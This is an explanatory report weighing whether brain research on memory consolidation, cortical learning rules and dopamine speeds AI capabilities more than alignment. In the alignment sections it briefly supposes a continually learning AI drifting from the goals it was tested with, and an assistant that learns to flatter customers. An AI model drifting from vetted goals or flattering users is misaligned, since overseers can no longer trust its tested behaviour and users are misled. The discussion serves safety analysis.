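Replay can reduce catastrophic forgetting, but its store of past examples has to grow with the number of tasks. The brain may have another method. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow, and the enlarged synapses persist for months while the mouse learns other things. When experimenters selectively shrink them, the mouse loses the skill.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this into an algorithm called *elastic weight consolidation*. Suppose a network has learned task A and now has to learn task B. Ordinary training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the error on B. The new method minimises

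error on B + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢᴬ is its value after task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Fᵢ measures how important the weight is to task A, roughly by how sharply the error on A would rise if the weight moved. The penalty works like a set of springs that pull the weights back towards their old values, with stiffer springs on the important ones.

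For example, suppose two weights both equal 1 after task A, with importances of 9 and 1, and task B requires them to add up to 4. With λ at 1, raising each weight by 1 gives a penalty of ½ × (9 × 1² + 1 × 1²) = 5. The penalty is smallest when the important weight rises by only 0.2 and the other by 1.8, which gives ½ × (9 × 0.2² + 1 × 1.8²) = 1.8. The network therefore learns task B mainly by changing the weight that matters less for task A.

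Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, making each new task by scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way. An ordinary network forgot the old tasks. One with equally stiff springs on all its weights remembered the first task but could not learn the second properly. The network with importance-weighted springs did both, so the improvement came from weighting by importance, the part of the design based on the synapse experiments. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the main result on digits and found that the method made new tasks slightly harder to learn.

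The method did less well on Atari games. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on ten games in turn, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1 point for human-level play. Without the penalty, the total score stayed below 1. With it, the agent learned to play several games but scored lower than ten separate networks trained on one game each. The agent also had a separate replay store and a few separate weights for each game, so the penalty was not solely responsible for its performance. Performance suffered when the researchers disturbed weights that the method had rated as irrelevant, so the method underestimates how much some weights matter.

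Here too, engineers could have derived the penalty without neuroscience. It follows from a standard statistical approximation, and French and Chater had used a similar approximation in a small model in 2002.

### Continual learning as a gap in AI

*Continual learning* means learning new things during use, without a separate training phase and without losing old knowledge. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers convened by the US National Science Foundation, lists the lack of continual learning among the main weaknesses of current AI. It notes that a doctor improves with every patient, while a medical imaging system trained at one hospital performs worse at another with different scanners and cannot correct itself. Marblestone also writes in *Asterisk* that no current AI is capable of fully continuous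 learning.

Developers have substitutes for continued learning. They let models search documents, and they have lengthened the text a model can consider at once from thousands to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Zador and colleagues regard these as workarounds that leave the model's own knowledge unchanged, and they recommend complementary learning systems instead. They also call for more research and training in neuroscience-inspired AI, so they have an interest in the answer. Marblestone acknowledges that many AI researchers think a large enough model may not need to keep learning, and Zador and colleagues concede that models without this ability are still improving rapidly. Some companies are investing in the opposite view, including Flourish, which is building hippocampus-inspired memory.

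The label "brain-inspired" deserves checking against what a system does. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a network with two linked modules, a fast one that works through candidate steps and a slow one that updates a more abstract plan. Its designers said they drew on the brain's hierarchy and its use of several timescales. With only 27 million parameters and 1,000 training examples, the network did well on Sudoku, mazes and ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. The slow module keeps a plan for one puzzle and does not build up lifelong memories, so the network tests pairing fast and slow systems more than it tests continual learning.

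Pairing the two modules turned out to matter little. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) replaced the two four-layer modules with a single eight-layer fast module and got similar performance. It adds that the ARC Prize team, which runs the ARC contest, had found much the same with a plain transformer, the standard architecture of language models. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that the gains may come largely from recurrence, in which the network passes its output back through itself many times before answering. The Tiny Recursive Model does this with one network of 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the two-module model. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 45 per cent on the first version of ARC. An average paid online worker solves 77 per cent of that version's public test puzzles.

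Recurrence arguably has a biological origin too, since Hassabis and colleagues trace early recurrent networks to neuroscience, but engineers have had those networks for decades. The hierarchy was the new idea from the brain, and the model worked almost as well without it.

### What alignment could gain, and the problem of drift

Memory research might help alignment by preserving good behaviour as a model learns new things. Fine-tuning a model on new material can degrade what it learned before, which may include its safety training. A developer could use something like elastic weight consolidation to protect the weights that safe behaviour depends on. This may be unreliable, because in the Atari experiments the method misidentified which weights were safe to change. It would also protect only the behaviour that developers had measured, and it could preserve a bad goal just as it could a good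 one.

A separate store of events might also help language models indicate when they don't know something. Zador and colleagues attribute the models' confident fabrication partly to the lack of any record of what they have and have not experienced, which such a store might provide. People might also be able to read or delete items in the store more easily than they can edit a network's weights, though this advantage would shrink as the system consolidated its memories into the weights.

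The main worry is that a system that keeps learning may drift away from the goals it had when people tested it. If the delivery-time program from the first section began learning from customers' orders after passing its tests, people could no longer rely on those test results, or on earlier studies of its internal workings, to predict what it does. If thousands of copies learned from different users, each copy would need to be tested again.

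Replay could make drift worse. A system that learns on the job partly chooses its own training data, a feedback problem that Mnih and colleagues described in agents that play Atari games. If the system also replays its most rewarding experiences more often, as the hippocampus seems to, a small flaw in what it finds rewarding could grow. But if a system can't learn on the job, the people it works for can't correct it without retraining it.

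As a compromise, a system could copy the brain's division of labour by storing new experiences separately during use and updating its main network only at intervals. Developers could then test each updated version before releasing it. These tests would catch some drift, though the stored experiences could still influence behaviour between tests. Updating at intervals would also delay the improvements that make continual learning attractive to customers.

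### The balance for a funder

Past research on the hippocampus probably did little to bring powerful AI closer, because replay did not depend on it and elastic weight consolidation only partly solved catastrophic forgetting. Future research carries more risk. If AI does not need continual learning, new findings about memory will make little difference to either capabilities or alignment. If AI does need it, a finding that made it work could bring powerful AI forward considerably and make safety tests less reliable, so its effect on alignment might even be negative. General research on how the brain stores and consolidates memories therefore leans toward capabilities, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

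Projects that look for a rule engineers could copy need the most caution. One such rule would specify which old memories the brain mixes with a new one during replay, which Kumaran and colleagues list as an open question. A study of how dementia damages the hippocampus is much less likely to yield such a rule. A funder who wants to improve safety would do better to support work that measures how artificial networks' goals change as they keep learning, and tests whether protecting particular weights prevents this.

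## Research on how the cortex learns

The theory of complementary learning systems holds that the cortex learns slowly from memories that the hippocampus replays. It doesn't specify how each synapse, or connection between neurons, should change so that the animal does better next time. Neuroscientists have worked on that question for decades without settling it. Byrnes hopes they answer it last, because he thinks the details would help a lot with building powerful AI but only slightly with making it safe.

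### The credit assignment problem

When a tennis player hits the ball into the net, a huge number of synapses contributed to the stroke. Working out which to change, and in which direction, is the *credit assignment problem*. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation.

An invented network has one input, two hidden neurons called A and B, and one output. A's activity is 2 times the input, B's is 1 times the input, and the output is 3 × A − 1 × B. An input of 1 therefore gives an output of 5. If the right answer is 7, the output is 2 too low. Raising A would increase the output, while raising B would lower it further. Backpropagation calculates each hidden neuron's error by multiplying the output error by the weight between that neuron and the output. A's error is 2 × 3 = 6, and B's is 2 × (−1) = −2.

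Each weight then changes by the product of a small learning rate, the error of the neuron it leads to, and the activity of the neuron it comes from. With a rate of 0.01, A's input weight rises from 2 to 2.06 and B's falls from 1 to 0.98. A's output weight rises from 3 to 3.04 and B's rises from −1 to −0.98. The same input now gives 5.30, which is closer to 7.

A deeper network repeats the calculation from the last layer back to the first:

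δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) × f′(aₗ)

Here δₗ lists the errors of the neurons in layer l. Wₗ₊₁ᵀ holds the weights from that layer to the next, used in reverse, and f′(aₗ) is how strongly each neuron currently responds to a change in its input.

### Why neurons seem unable to do this

Finding A's error requires multiplying the output's error by 3, the strength of the synapse from A to the output. But that synapse carries signals only forwards, so a return path would need its own synapse of the same strength, and the two would have to stay equal as the forward one changed during learning. Neuroscientists have found no mechanism that copies strengths in this way.

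The signals are also in the wrong place. A synapse can respond to the activity of the two neurons it joins and to widely spreading chemicals such as dopamine, but B's error of −2 depends on an output error and a weight elsewhere in the network.

The timing of backpropagation also seems hard to reconcile with the cortex. Backpropagation runs the network forwards, stores every neuron's activity, and then sends the errors back one layer at a time, so they reach the early layers last. The cortex receives a continuous stream of input and has no obvious pause for errors to travel back.

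*Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) also points out that standard backpropagation requires a correct answer for every input, which animals rarely get. This objection is weaker than the others because a network can learn by predicting what it will see or hear next, as language models do with text, and using what actually comes next as the correct answer.

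### How the cortex might manage anyway

*Feedback alignment* sends errors back through fixed random weights, which don't have to match the forward weights. If the random weights for A and B are both 1, each neuron gets an error of 2, which is wrong for B. The network usually still learns. A hidden neuron with a positive feedback weight learns to be active when the output should be higher. Its activity then helps raise the output at the right times, so training makes its forward weight positive too.

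A faster variant, *direct feedback alignment*, sends the output error straight to every layer:

δₗ = (Bₗ × output error) × f′(aₗ)

where Bₗ is a fixed table of random weights. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, argue that a fixed table cannot capture what the later layers do, since their effect on the output changes with the input. They gave each layer a small helper network that learns to predict the right answer from that layer's activity, and passed the output error back through the helper. This improves accuracy, but it also restores part of the biological problem, because the error now travels backwards through the helper's own weights.

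In *predictive coding*, neurons first adjust their activity to reduce prediction errors, and only then do the weights change. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, write the quantity that the neurons reduce as

E = ½ Σ (hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁))²

where hₖ is the activity of layer k and fₖ(hₖ₋₁) is the activity that the layer before it predicts. To see how this assigns credit, remove B from the invented network, which leaves an output of 3 × 2 = 6, and hold the output at the right answer, 7. A can reduce the total error by moving away from its predicted value of 2, and it settles at 2.3. The remaining errors are 0.3 at A and 7 − 3 × 2.3 = 0.1 at the output. A's error is 3 times the output error, the same ratio as in backpropagation. Each weight can now change using only the error at one end and the activity at the other.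 Most versions still need matching weights in both directions, though, and the neurons take time to settle.

A third proposal uses the shape of real neurons. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, note that most artificial neurons reduce all their inputs to a single weighted sum, whereas the cortex's pyramidal neurons process signals separately along branches called dendrites. Dendrites near the cell body mostly receive signals from earlier stages of processing. A long dendrite that reaches towards the brain's surface receives many signals from later stages. If the long dendrite carried an error, the rule for a synapse near the cell body could be

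change in weight = learning rate × signal in the long dendrite × activity of the incoming neuron

The neuron could keep passing on ordinary signals while it learned, so it would not need separate phases. The long dendrite also carries signals about context, so the brain would need a way to separate these from the error. In 2018, Sacramento, Senn and colleagues proposed a model in which nearby inhibitory neurons learn to cancel the feedback they can predict, and what remains serves as the error. They tested it on handwritten digits.

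The brain may also avoid some of the problem. Byrnes points to regions such as the cerebellum, where huge numbers of granule cells seem to mix their inputs more or less at random. Some of the mixtures are useful by chance, and a single layer of adjustable synapses can learn which ones. The error then has to reach only that layer, which is much easier for neurons to do than passing errors through many layers.

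### How close the alternatives come to backpropagation

Until recently, most of these rules worked well only on small problems. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers, but on simple classification tasks. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports results close to backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet, which has about a thirteenth as many images as ImageNet. Kerjan and colleagues moved to full-size ImageNet in June 2026.

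*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest language models trained with a local rule, which have up to 2 billion parameters. It splits each model into two or four blocks and passes no error between them. Each block learns separately to predict the next piece of text. All the blocks make their predictions through a copy of the last block's output layer, to keep their representations compatible.

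| Learning rule | Network and test | Accuracy | Accuracy with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | 32-layer convolutional network, ImageNet | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| Direct feedback alignment | Small Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 0.7% | 73.6% |
| Helper networks (Lin and colleagues) | 32-layer convolutional network, ImageNet | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| Helper networks (Lin and colleagues) | Small Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 66.3% | 73.6% |
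| Predictive coding (Kerjan and colleagues) | 10-layer convolutional network, ImageNet | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| Local prediction in two blocks (Yin and colleagues) | Language model with 2 billion adjustable numbers, six language tests | 45.8% | 46.1% |

Several of these methods still rely on backpropagation. Lin and colleagues divided their ImageNet networks into three blocks and used ordinary backpropagation inside each, and Yin and colleagues also used it inside blocks. Accuracy falls further below that of full backpropagation as the blocks get smaller. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, Lin and colleagues' convolutional network scored 55.4 per cent with four blocks and 50.5 per cent with sixteen, compared with 68.0 per cent for backpropagation throughout.

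The predictive coding result also used a step that is hard to imagine in a brain, comparing two settled states of the network, one nudged towards the right answer and the other away from it. A version that needs only one state scored about a percentage point lower. The two-state version left the right label out of its top five guesses for 13.2 per cent of images, only slightly better than the 15.3 per cent of the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) concludes that predictive coding offers no practical benefit over backpropagation at present, and that nobody knows whether it can train standard transformers.

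Yin and colleagues' method saves memory because each block can discard its stored activity without waiting for the others. In some set-ups, training also ran up to 1.44 times as fast as the best backpropagation run they measured. But they developed the method by analysing how local learning fails in language models, and needed no new finding about the cortex.

### Looking for error signals in living brains

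Francioni, Harnett and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the dendrite proposal in mice and first released the work in 2023. They connected two small groups of neurons in a mouse's cortex to a display. Activity in one group rotated a striped pattern towards a target that earned a reward, and activity in the other rotated it away. Because the experimenters chose the groups, they knew what a correct error signal for each neuron would look like.

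The neurons' long dendrites carried signals that reflected reward and error, and the sign of these signals depended on the neuron's group. Disrupting them impaired learning. A chemical that spread evenly through the region could not have given neighbouring neurons opposite signals, so this is good evidence that the cortex can tailor its teaching signals to individual neurons. It is much weaker evidence for anything like backpropagation, because the neurons controlled the display directly and the experiment therefore did not test whether the cortex can assign credit to neurons several steps away from the result.

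In a May 2026 profile from the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, Denis Turcu describes a model inspired by two types of synapse in a detailed map of mouse cortex. His team suspects, but has not established, that one type learns from local information and the other from global information, and that synapses can switch between them. The model therefore alternates between backpropagation and Hebbian learning, in which neurons that are active together strengthen their connection.

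Researchers have also tried to identify the brain's learning rule by training networks with different rules and checking which network ends up most like the brain. This has worked poorly for vision. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares networks trained with four rules against scans of people looking at pictures. Untrained networks matched the first visual area better than those trained with backpropagation. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) reports that training reduced the match under biologically plausible rules too. We can't learn much about how the brain trains itself from a match that networks achieve without training. Lin and colleagues had a more encouraging result in the prefrontal cortex, where their method produced activity closer to that of recorded neurons than backpropagation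 did, but they tested only one data set.

### Whether one algorithm serves the whole cortex

In the 1970s, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all parts of the cortex run much the same learning algorithm, a hypothesis called *cortical uniformity*. If he was right, a discovery about one patch of cortex would apply to the rest, making it far more valuable to AI. In Asterisk, Marblestone describes the cortex as a learning machine that could be trained to drive a car or to generate language, depending on its input.

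Some of the best evidence comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory, which redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use them to see, though the cells' map of angles was less orderly than a normal one. Children who lose part of the cortex early in life can sometimes use other parts instead. The structure of the cortex also changes smoothly from older regions with three layers of cells to newer ones with six, which suggests that the two run related algorithms.

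The hypothesis allows for differences between areas of the cortex, such as the thickness of their layers, the shapes of their neurons and their connections to the rest of the brain. Byrnes compares these differences to the settings and wiring that engineers choose for a neural network, which can vary while the learning algorithm stays the same. The risk is that almost any difference can be explained this way. If each area's settings were complicated enough, an engineer who had the shared algorithm would still lack most of what makes the cortex work.

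Critics also argue that evolution gives the cortex useful wiring before it learns anything. In animals that have never opened their eyes, neurons in the visual cortex already respond most strongly to edges at particular angles. But waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open, and the cortex may have learned from those. Mice with abnormal waves develop disrupted visual responses, which supports this explanation but doesn't rule out some innate wiring. Innate wiring would be stronger evidence against the claim that the cortex learns from scratch than against uniformity, since every area could start with useful connections and still learn by the same rule.

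Brain scans that show separate areas for faces, speech and movement are also consistent with uniformity. Byrnes imagines that aliens drop a trained image classifier on a world without machine learning. Most scientists there catalogue its parts and find one that detects corners and another that detects red circles. A few work out that a single training procedure produced all of them. Both groups are right, but only the second could build a classifier for a different task.

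Byrnes has guessed that if someone found the exact algorithm for one part of the cortex, superhuman AI would be years but not decades away. The estimate would be much longer if each area had its own algorithm, because researchers would have to start again for every area. The evidence favours a substantial shared algorithm, but not strongly enough to predict how soon superhuman AI would follow its discovery.

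### Byrnes's case for understanding the cortex late

A system that learns from scratch forms its own concepts, so its programmers don't know in advance where in the network a concept such as "another person's suffering" will end up. To make the system care about suffering, they would need a way to attach a motive to a concept they can't locate. Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem does something like this in people, through the circuits behind social instincts.

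He therefore wants neuroscientists to understand the steering subsystem first and the cortex second, ideally with a very long gap between them. If they understood the cortex first, people would be experimenting with powerful learning algorithms, perhaps hoping to make them compassionate, without knowing how. Understanding the steering subsystem first is less risky because drives can't do much without a powerful learner to act on them.

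Byrnes thinks neuroscience is on course to understand the brain's learning subsystem before its steering subsystem, which he considers the wrong order. The researchers with the most talent for algorithms mostly study the learning subsystem, and they look at the steering subsystem mainly where it sends signals to the learner. Byrnes would rather they studied how the brain calculates a reward than how the reward updates what the brain has learned. He also expects the cortex to be easier to understand, since it repeats one design while the steering subsystem contains hundreds of specialised circuits.

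He thinks the decisive consideration about timing is that alignment researchers will have longer to prepare if powerful AI arrives later. A delay would also make it more likely that another kind of AI is developed first, but he doesn't think this counts much for or against delay. In the meantime, international relations and computer security could improve or get worse, chips will probably become cheaper, and every year brings some chance of an engineered pandemic. He sees no strong reason in these changes to prefer an earlier or a later date.

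He may be dismissing the last two too quickly. If another kind of AI arrives first, delaying research on the cortex gives alignment researchers no extra time, so the decisive consideration applies only if AI based on the cortex comes first. A late discovery would also be more dangerous in one respect, because cheaper chips would let developers run the new algorithm at enormous scale immediately. These points don't reverse his conclusion, but they make the benefit of delay smaller than it first appears.

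### Holding back ideas

Byrnes applies the argument to his own work. He says he has some ideas about the details of the cortical algorithm that he hasn't seen in the literature, though they may be wrong or already known, and he doesn't plan to publish them or pursue them much. Before publishing one post that worried him, he asked a couple of people to read it, and neither saw a problem. He has also welcomed the idea of a small review board for such cases.

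He believes he adds almost nothing to the effort to work out the cortex, compared with people who have done it full-time for decades, which complicates the case for secrecy. He hopes to add more than that to AI safety. If so, his silence barely delays work on the cortex, and it does little harm apart from making part of his reasoning harder for others to check. Secrecy would matter far more at a laboratory with a cortical algorithm that worked better than existing AI, but that laboratory would also have much stronger reasons to publish or sell it.

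### Replies to the argument

The strongest reply is that machines already have a learning rule that works. In almost every comparison above, backpropagation is the benchmark for the brain-inspired rules. Byrnes answers that large language models will plateau before they transform the world, and that software running the cortex's algorithm would learn from as little data as the cortex does. So far, language models trained with backpropagation have kept improving rapidly, which is evidence against a plateau. His point about data is stronger, since a child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. But that advantage may come from the brain's architecture, its innate training signals or its use of replay. All the rules in the table did worse than backpropagation on the same training data, several by a wide margin, so these results are no evidence that the advantage comes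 from the learning rule.

Another possibility is that the brain's learning rules suit only the brain's hardware. A neuron has to learn from nearby signals because long connections take a lot of resources to grow, while a computer can copy a weight to wherever it is needed. Al Mubasher and Awad argue that current chips suit backpropagation because they work best on large, dense blocks of arithmetic and handle scattered local updates poorly. Byrnes expects researchers to adapt cortical algorithms to ordinary chips long before those algorithms do anything impressive. The evidence partly supports him. Lin and colleagues estimate that, in a 32-layer network with all the blocks running in parallel, their backward step would take less than a quarter as long as backpropagation's. Engineers have also run direct feedback alignment on processors that compute with scattered light. Local rules could therefore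 make AI cheaper to train even if they never make it learn better.

Some people expect a cortical algorithm to work badly for years before it works well, which would give everyone time to notice the danger and practise on weak versions. Byrnes replies that this slow phase has already lasted for decades. He expects nobody outside the field to pay attention until the algorithm can do something important that existing AI can't do more cheaply, and he thinks it will be close to superintelligence by then. Predictive coding fits both views, since it has improved gradually but still only matches the image classifiers of the early 2010s. The two sides disagree about how far a cortical algorithm would still be from superintelligence when it overtook other AI. As language models improve, the algorithm would have to be more capable to overtake them, which makes a sudden jump more plausible but also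 makes the algorithm less important.

The last reply is that learning rules matter to alignment as well as capabilities. A reward does not fully determine which goals a system learns. Two assistants trained on customers' ratings might score equally well even though one has learned to solve people's problems and the other to flatter them. Which goal a system learns could depend on how the learning rule spreads credit among the network's connections. Perhaps something about cortical learning helps explain why few people pursue a single aim regardless of the consequences. Byrnes is open to the possibility, but he knows of no major change to the cortical algorithm that would leave it working as well, and he thinks that how the brain calculates rewards matters much more.

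There is little evidence either way, because researchers usually compare learning rules on tasks such as labelling pictures, where the network has no goals to examine. Yin and colleagues did find a difference relevant to interpretability when they read predictions from the intermediate stages of two language models. In the model trained with their local rule, these predictions matched the final answer 71 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 16 to 51 per cent in the one trained with backpropagation. A model whose intermediate stages are easier to read might be easier to supervise, but this advantage, like the gain in speed, came from engineering.

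### A small but real lean towards capabilities

Byrnes is probably right that this research speeds up capabilities more than it helps alignment. A finding about how the cortex learns would help people build a capable system whatever its goals, while the benefits for alignment are speculative. But the effect may be small. If there is a one in ten chance that powerful AI will depend on the cortical algorithm, and a project would bring the discovery of that algorithm forward by a month, the project's expected c is a tenth of a month, or about three days. Most projects would do less, because so many laboratories are working on the same question that another would soon make the same finding.

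This harm is too small to justify opposing research on the cortex that could help people with epilepsy or stroke. But it is large enough to rule out funding a search for the cortex's learning rule as safety work, especially if the plan includes testing the rule in large artificial networks. A funder interested in whether learning rules shape goals could test this without new brain data, by training the same network on the same rewards with several existing rules and comparing what each version pursues in unfamiliar situations.

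## Research on dopamine and reward learning in the basal ganglia

An animal can learn from success only if its brain registers that something went better than expected. Neurons in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine seem to do much of this. They send signals to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions, and especially to the striatum, the largest of them. AI researchers were the first to write down the equation that is now the leading theory of what these neurons signal, so the field is a good test of how much neuroscience has contributed to AI.

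### The temporal-difference error

A program that has just lost a long game can't easily tell which of its moves were bad. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, lets it learn before the game ends by comparing each of its predictions with the next one. The difference is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here, s is the situation the learner has just left, and s′ is the one it has entered. V(s) and V(s′) are its estimates of the total future reward from each, and r is any reward it received on the way. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner adds a fraction of δ to V(s), which raises the estimate if things went better than predicted (δ is positive) and lowers it if they went worse (δ is negative).

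Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment, a pause follows, and then a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 1, and the learner corrects each estimate by half the error. On the first trial, only the juice produces an error, 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the estimate for the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from the light to the pause produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the estimate for the light to 0.25. The juice now produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Over further trials, the error at the juice keeps shrinking and the estimate for the light keeps rising.

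| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

By the tenth trial, nearly all the error has moved from the juice to the light. It stays there because the learner can't predict when the light will come on. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error when it was due is about 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

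### What the monkeys' neurons did

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) matched this pattern to recordings from monkeys. A monkey received a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of its dopamine neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice.

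When the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its usual rate at exactly the time the juice should have come, more than a second after the light. Nothing else happened at that moment, so the dip must have reflected a prediction about when the juice would arrive. A signal of pleasure or reward alone would not explain the dip.

The match depended on an assumption that the brain keeps a separate internal marker for each moment after the light. Schultz and colleagues needed this assumption to get the timing right, but they admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain does so. Reviewers were also slow to accept the theory. Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals rejected an earlier paper on it seven times before one published it in 1996.

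### Psychology, then engineering, then dopamine

The idea of learning from surprise came from experiments on animal behaviour. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn almost nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. In 1972 the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner proposed a rule in which animals learn from the gap between the outcome they predicted and the one they got. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) recounts that this rule ignored the timing of events within a trial. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists, developed TD learning to fix this.

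Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the early 1980s, over a decade before anyone matched the algorithm to dopamine. In 1992, Gerald Tesauro of IBM used it to train a backgammon program that played nearly as well as the best people. Neuroscientists therefore explained the recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons with a method that AI researchers already had.

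Behavioural psychology is more likely to have sped up AI than research on the basal ganglia is, but engineers might have managed without the psychology too. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a draughts program that adjusted its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of later positions, which is close to TD learning.

### Distributional reinforcement learning

The same thing happened with a newer algorithm, *distributional reinforcement learning*, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017. Standard TD learning predicts the average future reward, but the average can be an outcome that never happens, as when a jump across a gap ends in either safety or a fatal fall. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts how likely each possible reward is.

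One version does this with many predictors that weigh good and bad surprises differently. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10, with equal probability. A predictor that weighs both kinds of surprise equally settles at 5, the average. An optimistic predictor that gives good surprises three times the weight settles at 7.5, because a surprise of +2.5 with triple weight balances one of −7.5. A pessimistic predictor with the opposite weighting settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 would be a good surprise for the pessimistic predictor and a bad one for the optimistic predictor.

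Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) report in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* that distributional reinforcement learning can at least double the performance of deep learning systems. That success led them to ask whether the brain uses it too. With a Harvard laboratory, they analysed recordings from the dopamine neurons of mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. If every neuron compared the reward with the same average, all the neurons should switch from firing less than usual to firing more than usual at about the same reward size, whereas if the brain had optimistic and pessimistic predictors, they should switch at different sizes.

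The neurons switched from firing less than usual to firing more than usual at very different reward amounts, some between the two smallest rewards and others between the two largest. When the mice got 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly more than usual and 10 fired significantly less. A neuron's switching point in half of the trials predicted its switching point in the other half, so noise would not explain the variation. Differences between animals would not explain it either, because the mouse with the most recorded cells had both kinds of neuron. The neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones also tended to have higher switching points, as the algorithm predicts.

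In a second task, smells signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of a reward to the mice. Ten of 31 neurons responded optimistically to the 50 per cent smell and nine pessimistically, when chance alone would have produced about three such neurons in total. Later work has looked for the same code elsewhere. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports optimistic and pessimistic neurons in part of the frontal cortex, and Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked in the striatum in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*.

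Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) argued in the DeepMind article *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* that the mouse result "validates" the algorithm and gives more confidence that AI research is on the right track. But the algorithm had already worked well on Atari games, so this confirmation added little.

### How much the field has sped up AI

The two best-known successes of dopamine research both started from algorithms that AI researchers already had. DeepMind's 2013 Atari agent, often cited as an example of AI drawing on dopamine research, used a form of temporal-difference learning that engineers had developed in the 1980s. If nobody had ever recorded from a dopamine neuron, AI would probably be at most a few months behind where it is now.

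Despite this history, dopamine research could contribute more to AI in future, and some newer findings do suggest ideas for AI systems. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, 2025) reports that dopamine neurons have different discount factors, so some give weight mostly to immediate rewards and others give more weight to later ones. According to Harvard University, the researchers also built artificial agents with several discount factors, which solved complex tasks more efficiently than agents with one. But Google researchers had already tried several discount factors in game-playing agents in 2019, so this idea, too, had reached AI without the dopamine recordings.

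*On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning* describes another candidate. The striatum contains two opposed pathways. In the model, one emphasises an action's good outcomes and the other its bad ones, and dopamine strengthens whichever pathway suits the current surroundings. In simulations, this helped learning where rewards were rare, a common difficulty in training AI.

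### Challenges to the theory

Since 2022, a group led by Vijay Namboodiri at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has argued that dopamine signals whether an event is a likely cause of something that matters, not a prediction error. In the group's theory, an animal that receives a reward looks back to work out what came before it.

Qian and colleagues tested the two theories in mice. They taught the mice that one smell meant a 75 per cent chance of water, then gave some of them extra water at other times without warning. Those mice licked less in response to the smell, and their dopamine response to it shrank. Other mice got the same extra water, but a different smell came before it. They kept licking in response to the first smell, and their dopamine response to it fell much less.

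The smell had become a less distinctive sign of water by the same amount in both groups, so simple measures of cause and effect predict the same change in both. The looking-back theory also failed to fit the results. TD learning can explain the difference between the groups. Unannounced water makes the wait between trials more valuable, so the smell is less of an improvement on waiting. When another smell announces the extra water, TD learning assigns the added value to that smell instead of to the wait.

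This explanation works only if the mouse represents the wait in a suitable way. Two of the versions of TD learning Qian and colleagues tried made the wrong predictions. It is hard to refute a theory if its assumptions about what an animal represents can be changed to fit the data, and the internal time markers of 1997 had the same problem. Qian and colleagues partly addressed this by training neural networks with TD learning. The networks developed representations like those in the best version without anyone choosing them.

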